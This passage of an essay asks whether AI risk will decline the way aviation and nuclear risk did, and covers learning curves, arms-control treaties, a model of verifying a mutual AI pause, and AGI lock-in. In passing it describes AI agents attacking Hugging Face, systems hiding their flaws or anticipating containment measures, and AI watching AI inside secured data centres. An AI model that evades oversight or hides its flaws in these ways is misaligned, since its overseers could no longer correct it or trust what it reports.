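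The latest figures are less smooth. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths in 2025, and two crashes caused 77 percent of those deaths. Over longer periods, fatal accidents are still becoming rarer, from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25, a fall of about 5 percent a year. The rate of all accidents, most of them not fatal, has hardly changed. IATA gives an average of 1.27 per million flights for the past five years and 1.31 for the past ten.

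Barnett credits safer flying to collision-avoidance systems and other technology, extensive training, and the work of safety agencies. One such agency, the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes but does not write the rules, so it has little reason to defend past decisions. Airliners carry recorders that usually survive a crash. Because airlines fly the same models for decades, one investigation can protect passengers on thousands of similar planes.

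Air safety seems to depend on institutions as well as aircraft. In 2018–22, passengers in the least safe group of countries died 36.5 times as often per boarding as those in the safest group, even though airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft models. Accident investigation is still patchy. IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63 percent of the accident reports they owed for 2019–23, and only 19 percent in Africa.

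### Fitting a learning curve

Romney Duffey, a nuclear engineer, and John Saull, an aviation safety specialist, proposed that accident rates fall in a similar way in every technology. In their theory, people learn from accidents, so the rate drops quickly while accidents are common and slows as it approaches a minimum. The accident rate is

λ(ε) = λ_m + (λ_0 − λ_m) · e^(−kε)

where ε is accumulated experience, such as hours flown, λ_0 is the rate at the start, λ_m is the floor and k is the speed of learning.

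Suppose a machine has 100 accidents per million hours when it is new, 55 after ten million hours of use, and 32.5 after twenty million. The first drop is 45 and the second is 22.5, half as large. If each later drop is half the one before, the later drops will add up to 22.5, and the rate will level off at 10 accidents per million hours.

The estimated floor is very sensitive to small errors. If the third figure were 35, the same calculation would give a floor of 19, and if it were 30, the floor would be below zero. Early data can therefore show that a technology is getting safer but reveal very little about the danger that will remain, which for AI is the post-peril risk.

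Duffey (2008), in *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction*, reports that one version of the curve fits about 800 data points from 200 years of accidents and errors. Duffey rescales each data set so that the error rate starts at one and ends near zero, and measures experience as a share of the maximum accumulated. Most declining curves look much the same after that, so the fit is less impressive than it sounds. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) criticises older learning models more generally for assuming the levelling-off that they should explain. Barnett doubts that aviation has reached a floor.

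*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) cites evidence that individuals' error rates stop falling much after about six months of experience. But aviation kept improving for decades, presumably because engineers and regulators kept changing the equipment and procedures that pilots relied on.

The curve also assumes that people keep using much the same technology. If a new design replaced the machine in the example every ten million hours, and each new design started again at 100 accidents per million hours, the average rate would stay at about 75, even though each design became safer during its life. Carrying safety knowledge over to the next design can therefore matter more than learning quickly about the present one.

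### Rarer accidents and larger disasters

Nuclear power shows that a falling accident rate can also hide the harm that matters most. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) estimated the cost of 175 nuclear accidents. The rate of accidents costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s, and dropped markedly after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Since then it has been roughly stable at 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide.

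After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the typical nuclear accident also became about 3.5 times less costly, but the distribution of costs developed a very heavy tail. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. On the fitted curve, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Each tenfold range of costs therefore adds almost three times as much to the expected damage as the range below it, up to some physical limit, so preventing most small accidents would barely change the total.

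Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, without accounting for any improvements made since Fukushima. Their estimates are uncertain because they depend on a few extreme events. In a 2015 draft, they also acknowledged that better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the fall in the typical cost of an accident. Nuclear power still kills far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity.

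Better reactor designs might still make the worst nuclear accidents rarer. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, studied accident precursors and attributed 95 percent of the risk to outside causes. They calculated that new designs focused on those causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one per 300 years of worldwide operation. Engineers would have to target the worst accidents directly, because the general accident rate is a poor guide to them.

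### When safety encourages risk

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992) that financial systems tend to become fragile during long periods of stability. After a crisis, borrowers are careful and earn enough to pay both the interest and the principal on their loans. As good years pass, more of them can pay only the interest and must keep renewing their loans. Eventually some can't pay even the interest unless the assets they bought keep rising in price. A small fall in prices can then ruin borrowers who would have survived it ten years earlier.

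Before the 2008 crisis, US house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s. Some investment banks held about $30 of assets for every dollar of their own capital, so a 3.3 percent fall in the value of those assets was enough to wipe out their capital. At $10 of assets per dollar of capital, the fall would have had to be 10 percent.

*Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) provides broader evidence for Minsky's idea, from 60 countries over up to two centuries. Debt tended to build up after unusually calm periods in markets, and this build-up made banking crises more likely. AI companies could make the same mistake if they responded to a few quiet years by dropping reviews and giving their systems more authority.

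The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how this can happen inside one organisation. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after several earlier flights. Because those flights had returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in cold weather, but managers overruled them. A seal failed, killing all seven astronauts.

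The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Nobody could tell who was right from the shuttle's 24 earlier successes, because even at 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79 percent.

Aviation's excellent record did not prevent a similar failure with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing employees. After a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing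 worked on new software, and a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane and Boeing redesigned the system, so the industry did learn, but only after failing to act on the first warning.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious failures are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however well they are managed. Complexity means that parts interact in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone has time to step in. A university is complex, but its staff can usually work around a failure, while operators at a nuclear power station may have only minutes. Adding safeguards can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

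Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory predicts. These "high-reliability organisations" included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Their staff reported small mistakes, rehearsed emergencies constantly, and let whoever knew most make urgent decisions, regardless of rank.

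The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow's supporters can say that a safe organisation just hasn't had its accident yet, and critics can say that any organisation that had an accident wasn't reliable enough. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using near misses with nuclear weapons and mostly sided with Perrow. Both sides agree that reliability takes constant effort, and the organisations the Berkeley group studied had years of practice with equipment that changed slowly.

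Large groups of AI agents fit Perrow's description well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined their discoveries in ways that OpenAI had not foreseen, and worked far too fast for people to follow. Developers can loosen the coupling by limiting communication between agents or making them easy to halt, as OpenAI has since tried to do. These measures would help less against agents that could anticipate them, a problem that neither theory had to consider.

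### Does AI meet the conditions for learning?

Boilers and airliners became safer under broadly similar conditions. Failures were frequent, and enough people survived to study them. Designs were stable enough for the lessons to apply to the next machine. Independent investigators often studied the causes, and insurers or companies stood to lose money from another accident. People also had decades to make improvements. British boilers became safer despite weak liability and few official inquiries, so not every condition has to hold throughout.

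AI already produces many failures that people survive, including the incidents of 2026, and these serve as warnings, but a system that hid its flaws would not provide them. Accidents can also be rare simply because people are cautious about using a technology. Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, gave this as the reason there were few computer-related accidents at the time, and warned that people were giving computers more control as the benefits became clearer.

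Designs change much faster in AI than they did in steam or aviation. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 two months apart. Successive models have a lot in common, so some safety knowledge probably carries over, but nobody has measured how much. Old designs can also stay dangerous, as Benjamin Sovacool points out in a University of Sussex article: new nuclear reactors do not remove the risk from old ones that are still running. An AI company can retire a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one it has published for anyone to download.

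Independent investigators have begun to examine AI accidents, but they depend heavily on the companies' cooperation, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. US air-crash investigators, by contrast, can take charge of the wreckage and compel witnesses to testify without the airline's consent.

Liability works only if whoever takes the risk can pay for the damage. Langlois and colleagues note that many steamboat owners were too poor to be worth suing. A large AI disaster could cost more than any company owns, and if it caused human extinction, there would be nobody to sue. Insurers can also struggle to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Fitch considered it impossible to gauge the hazard of a catastrophic boiler explosion, even though inspectors had recorded almost 1.7 million defects in ten years.

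Reducing risk quickly enough may be the hardest condition to meet. The risk of flying has halved about once a decade. At that pace, the 200-fold fall in risk that Thorstad's pessimist needs would take nearly 80 years. That could be fast enough if the risk starts low. If the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 0.2 percent and halves every decade, the chance of catastrophe over all future time is about 3 percent. If it starts at 10 percent, the chance is 76 percent, and most of the danger comes in the first ten years.

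### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work and are especially cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. They therefore expect people to meet most problems while these are still small enough to correct. They favour policies that make society more resilient over policies that assume superintelligence will soon arrive.

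Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan refined this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but do not assume this will lead to superintelligence. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They urge governments and other institutions to reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence. Their position is therefore that institutions can adapt, but that this will take effort.

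Critics answer that people can learn this way only if they survive their mistakes. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that with existential risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that the first time developers try to align a system powerful enough to kill everyone, they have to succeed, whatever they have learned from weaker systems.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether smaller failures will come first and resemble the large ones. The Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. It began in a company's own test, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented it. But it did not cause a catastrophe, and it led several organisations to change how they work. Institutions have a reasonable chance of keeping up if later failures also grow gradually, but the history of boilers and airliners is little reason for optimism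 if a system can go from harmless mistakes to taking permanent control within one or two generations.

That history is also a biased sample. Boilers and airliners come to mind because they became safe and people still use them. Hydrogen airships, asbestos insulation and leaded petrol did great harm, but people mostly gave them up instead of making them safe. No list of past technologies could include one that had ended civilisation. Airlines could abandon airships easily because aeroplanes soon did the job better. AI has no obvious substitute, so countries and companies that gave it up, or even limited it, would have to keep going without something they wanted.

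## Can rules and treaties keep a dangerous technology under control for decades?

Countries have sometimes limited technologies they wanted to keep. Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for AI, because governments that distrust one another have managed the danger for decades. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although several governments have come close.

### Fewer warheads

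*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, estimates that the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83 percent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, though President Kennedy thought in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 might have them by the 1970s.

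It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is due to treaties. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow for the cuts. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The Cold War had just ended, so both sides had less reason to keep such large arsenals, with or without a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably helped limit the number of nuclear states, but so did American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of making bomb material.

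The decline has also nearly stopped. The total still shrinks each year only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they have already retired. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, thinks new warheads will probably soon outnumber those being dismantled. The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

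### Fewer warheads and the chance of war

The size of the arsenals mostly affects how bad a nuclear war would be, not how likely one is to start. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and one such war in ten would cause an existential catastrophe. The risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is then 0.1 percent a year. If smaller arsenals mean that only one war in fifty would be that bad, the risk drops to 0.02 percent. If worse relations between the nuclear powers then make war five times as likely, the risk returns to 0.1 percent, even with far fewer warheads. Sobhan (2026) reports in *New START* a United Nations warning that the risk of nuclear use is now the highest in decades.

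Near misses are better evidence about the chance of war. Four of the best documented are:

- **January 1961.** An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.
- **October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
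- **November 1979.** A training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing.
- **September 1983.** Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm although he could not be sure.

Precursor analysis would require estimating how likely the last safeguard was to fail in each case. Engineers can estimate this for a switch by testing it, but nobody can rerun Petrov's shift with a hundred other officers to see how many would have reported an attack.

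*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, describes 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. The last was a standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–02. The report may list no later cases because the danger has fallen, or because governments often keep records of such incidents secret for decades.

Outcomes provide even less information. Eighty-one years without nuclear war rule out only a constant risk above about 3.7 percent a year. In a 2018 paper in *Science Advances*, Aaron Clauset tested whether the "long peace", the absence of very large wars between states since 1945, could be due to chance. He used records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build a model in which a new war starts about every two years on average and the odds of it reaching any given size never change. The model often produced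 quiet periods like the one since 1945. Clauset found that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out statistically.

The risk of a great war may still have fallen. Very large wars are so rare that a real decline could easily go undetected for a century. In a 2020 paper, Céline Cunen, Nils Hjort and Håvard Nygård looked at wars of all sizes and found signs of a shift towards less deadly ones, most likely around 1965. But if confirming a fall in the risk of great wars takes two centuries, nobody will be able to judge an AI treaty by counting the years without a catastrophe.

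### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023 because of American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied. China refuses to join talks until the other two make cuts.

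For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps US and Russian strategic weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals without building new missiles. Loading bombers would take days or weeks, and loading submarines would take months. The Federation considers a full expansion highly unlikely, but expects each side to plan for the worst now that it knows less about the other.

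The limits outlasted the inspections. American reports after 2023 found no large-scale Russian violation, although Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024. In February 2026, Russia's foreign minister said the country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Governments sometimes keep to an unenforceable limit because it suits their plans, but this kind of restraint can end as soon as either side decides it needs more weapons.

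### How long do rules last, and do they work?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues pooled 224 studies of treaties' effects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They found that trade and finance treaties usually worked, while treaties on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help. An average across so many subjects is a rough guide to a deal between two rivals, but it is a reason not to assume that signing a treaty changes much.

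National constitutions give a rough idea of how long fundamental rules last. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that half of all constitutions since 1789 lasted less than about 19 years, and only about a fifth reached 50. These figures imply that countries replace about 3.6 percent of constitutions each year before age 19 and about 3 percent each year between 19 and 50, so a constitution becomes only slightly safer with age. If the 3 percent rate continued, about one in twenty would last a century.

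A new constitution may keep most of the old rules, so replacing one is not always a failure. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend and when many groups help to write them. But if a ban on dangerous AI had the same life expectancy as a constitution, it would probably be gone within a generation, and the danger would return.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

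The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known exception to Hoffman's pattern. It phased out CFCs and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined. Production of these gases has fallen by about 99 percent. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

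Several conditions made this possible. A few chemical companies made most of the gases, and they could sell substitutes. The US government calculated that the United States would gain from a phase-out even if no other country joined. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments could also tighten the rules as scientists learned more.

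Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Detection took about six years, which was soon enough for the ozone layer because it changes slowly, but would be far too long for AI.

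AI meets one of these conditions, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. It doesn't meet most of the others. AI has no equivalent substitute, most governments see an advantage in having more of it, and a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

### Agreements on AI so far

Governments have begun to discuss AI risk but have not agreed on limits. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made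 with AI, but neither country put this in a written statement.

The incident channel may be the most useful result. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, as one of their first steps toward managing the nuclear danger together.

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web noted that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Neither initiative yet has enforcement, which Hoffman and colleagues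 found to matter.

Companies' promises have not lasted long either. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses. OpenAI's two pauses later that year show that companies will sometimes stop after a serious incident, but both were short and OpenAI could choose when to end them. A company that promised to stop for much longer would have more to lose the closer its competitors were.

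### What one country can do alone

Countries have the same problem as companies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends his model of hazard during the takeoff to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, and a leader that waits longer than that loses its lead.

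Some domestic rules could backfire. In one of Gan's examples, a monthly cap on risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the cap raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most at the end of the takeoff, when AI systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level.

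Lifland and colleagues are more optimistic about acting alone. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less advanced. Gan's model includes this effect, and some domestic policies reduce the total risk in it. For example, combining a steady limit on capability research with a large safety programme lowers the modelled chance of catastrophe from 80 to 41 percent. The effect of acting alone therefore depends on both when the rule slows development and by how much.

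A pause by both countries works much better. If both continue safety research during a 36-month pause, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 2.3 percent. This figure assumes that the danger to everyone ends when the first country completes the takeoff. If the follower's systems remain dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the benefit is much smaller. For a 24-month pause, the chance of a catastrophe is 7 percent under the first assumption and 79 percent under the second.

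### Why a pause gets harder to verify

A pause stops countries from training stronger AI, but they can keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumes research two years into the pause, it would therefore have 16 times as much computing power as at the start. It would still be as far behind the leader as before, but could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own research within that time.

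Gan uses a simple game to work out whether the two countries would keep such a deal. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time. If the other does respond in time, both race and the cheater gets 1.0. If p is the chance of detection in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Once p reaches about 32 percent, cheating is worth no more than the 2.5 from keeping the deal.

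The chance of detection depends on how closely the countries watch each other. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, then

p = 1 − e^(−m·w)

When w halves, m has to double to keep p at 32 percent. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, which is how much more it gains from pausing together than from racing. The table shows how the cost of monitoring grows in Gan's example, which assumes that a country can restart its research immediately.

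| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the deal is worth, and both countries would rather race. If monitoring were half as expensive, they would keep the deal until at least month 31.8, near the end of the planned three-year pause. If it were twice as expensive, they would never agree to a deal. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the deal would last only 10.9 months.

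The payoffs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because any growth in computing power leaves less time to respond if the limits on AI stay the same. An agreement can offset this with better monitoring or a larger reward for keeping to it. If both countries also had to do the same amount of safety research, which would make the pause safer, Gan's deal would last until month 25.5.

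The model also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage if it cheats and overtakes the leader during the pause. But in the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish the takeoff first. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower gains little by cheating. The danger is greater if a temporary lead is enough to win a war or disable the other side's computers.

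Fear of AI may help bring countries into an agreement, but higher risk can also make the agreement less stable. Gan reruns the game with the much higher risks of his takeoff model, in which racing has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start of the pause, a country that caught the other cheating would be better off staying paused than joining the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and monitoring cannot deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, but by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much.

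### What Plan A is meant to achieve

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a proposal called Plan A as a detailed scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They let AI improve under shared limits, pause its development in 2035 when it roughly matches the best human experts, and allow superintelligence in 2040.

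The delay is meant to let researchers use expert-level AI for safety research before anyone builds something stronger. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, explains that researchers would not trust these systems at first. Guards and inspectors would keep them inside secure data centres, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did. Once researchers trusted the systems enough, huge numbers of copies would work on alignment. If they had not solved it by 2040, the pause could continue.

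In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes four principles for governments: slow AI research down, require companies to publish it, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the progress reversible. The last principle addresses the problem that Gan models. If the deal collapsed after several years, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

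This could solve much of Gan's problem if it worked, because a country that cheated would lose most of its new computers once the other side noticed. But governments would have to put their most valuable industry where a rival could destroy it, and believe that the rival would do so only if they cheated.

The plan depends on finding nearly all the world's AI chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres. The project calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

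Gan's equations suggest that this estimate depends heavily on the supply of new chips. In his model, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. A secret project with 1.5 percent as much computing power would need more than 20 years if it never got any more chips, but only about four if its supply grew as fast as everyone else's. Controlling new chips is therefore more important than finding every old one. These figures leave out any ideas that the secret project could copy, even though Plan A would require companies to publish much of their research. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges great uncertainty about secret projects.

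Better algorithms could also undermine the plan by letting people train dangerous AI on much less hardware. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that governments should restrict the spread of AI research as they restrict nuclear secrets. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, but Astral Codex Ten predicts that verification will become impossible once someone can train a dangerous system on a university laboratory's computers, and gives this as a reason to finish within a few decades.

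In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that many of the necessary monitoring systems do not exist yet. He also argues that better monitoring can't give a government a reason to stay in the deal after its leaders or the balance of power change. New START supports his second point, since the United States and Russia had decades of experience with inspections and still let them lapse.

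Kokotajlo thinks AI gives countries a stronger motive for restraint than nuclear weapons did. A country's AI systems might turn against it, whereas its warheads are very unlikely to. A leader could also use superintelligence to end democracy at home, which is much harder with nuclear weapons. These are good reasons for governments to want a deal, if they believe the dangers are real.

He and his colleagues estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it does, he expects about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. On these estimates, Plan A would make the perilous period much safer but still very dangerous.

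Plan A's treaty would only have to last from 2029 to around 2040, which is more realistic than a permanent ban. If it were as durable as a new national constitution, it would have about a two in three chance of lasting that long, though it would be a poor safeguard over a thousand years. Around 2040, governments would hand control of their most dangerous powers, including nuclear weapons, to AI systems they had come to trust. People would still make ordinary political decisions, but the AI systems would refuse an unjustified order to start a nuclear war.

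### How AI could make rules permanent

Such a handover could make a rule last far longer than any treaty has. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it technically possible to lock in a very wide range of values. They think institutions run by AGI could, with high probability, pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has three steps.

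The first step is to preserve the goals exactly. People forget, change their minds and die, and later generations reinterpret what they wrote. Computers can store a detailed description of a set of values and correct errors in it. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of damage between checks, and the system repairs damaged copies to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged at the same check is about 0.03 percent. With eleven, it is less than one in a billion. This calculation assumes the copies fail independently, so an institution would need to keep them in different places and on different kinds of hardware.

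A written rule still needs interpretation when circumstances change. An institution could store AI minds that understand the rule's purpose and consult fresh copies whenever a new case came up. Because all the copies would start from the same saved state, their judgement would not drift over the centuries as a human court's does.

The next step is to carry out those goals. A human dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, take bribes or plan a coup. AGI systems could do all the work of these soldiers and officials, and copies could check one another for changes in behaviour. This requires alignment good enough to make the AI systems loyal to the chosen goals. Without it, the goals that last might be those of a misaligned AI.

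Finally, the institution has to survive. Finnveden and colleagues examine what has ended stable regimes, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. An institution with AGI could remove most of these causes. Its leaders would not have to die, its officials would not rebel, and it could suppress technologies that threatened it. If it also controlled most of the world's military and economic power, no foreign rival could defeat it. Backups stored in many places would protect it from natural disasters.

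Nobody has built anything like this, so the argument shows only that we know of no technical barrier to it. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he calls this one of the weakest parts of his case. An error that affected every copy at once, or an unforeseen circumstance, could still end such an institution. But lock-in would change the outlook for AI risk even if it kept a ban on dangerous AI in place for only ten thousand years, which is far longer than any constitution has lasted.

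### A safe tyranny

The same methods would protect a tyranny just as well. A dictator with an AI police force might have good reason to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI, since any of these could end the regime. The risk of human extinction would then be very low, but an existential catastrophe would already have happened, because people would have permanently lost the ability to choose a better future.

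So a fall in extinction risk is not enough to show that humanity has come safely through a time of perils. Suppose the first permanent institution has an 80 percent chance of being good and a 20 percent chance of being a tyranny, and that extinction is practically impossible under either. A graph of extinction risk would look the same in both cases, yet creating the institution would have carried a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe, twice Ord's estimate of the existential risk from unaligned AI this century. Creating a permanent institution is therefore a transition risk, even when it ends a state risk.

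Even well-meaning founders could do great harm by locking in their moral views. Many people in the past were sure of views that almost everyone now rejects, and a society that had made those views permanent could never have corrected the mistake. One answer is to make only a few rules permanent, such as bans on nuclear attacks and unsafe AI, and leave everything else open to change. Plan A proposes this kind of division. But an AI able to enforce even one rule against every government would be powerful enough to impose others, so the founders would have to get its goals right before giving it that power.

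## Why might the risk persist or compound?

Humanity could survive the arrival of very capable AI and still not be safe. A permanent rule against nuclear attacks and unsafe AI would protect people only from dangers that the people who wrote it had foreseen. If technology keeps advancing, new dangers may appear as fast as people deal with the old ones. Some writers fear a slower process, in which AI wears down society's resilience, or people's influence over society, without ever causing one decisive disaster.

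### An urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. No one has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

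His main example is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to make. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, almost any science student could eventually have destroyed a city.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here includes many events that would not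 be existential catastrophes, because the threshold is 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups. An AI system that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus might create this problem.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors gain by doing something that could devastate civilisation. In a nuclear standoff where whoever strikes first wins, each side has a reason to attack. Countries racing to build AI that they may not be able to control face a similar temptation.
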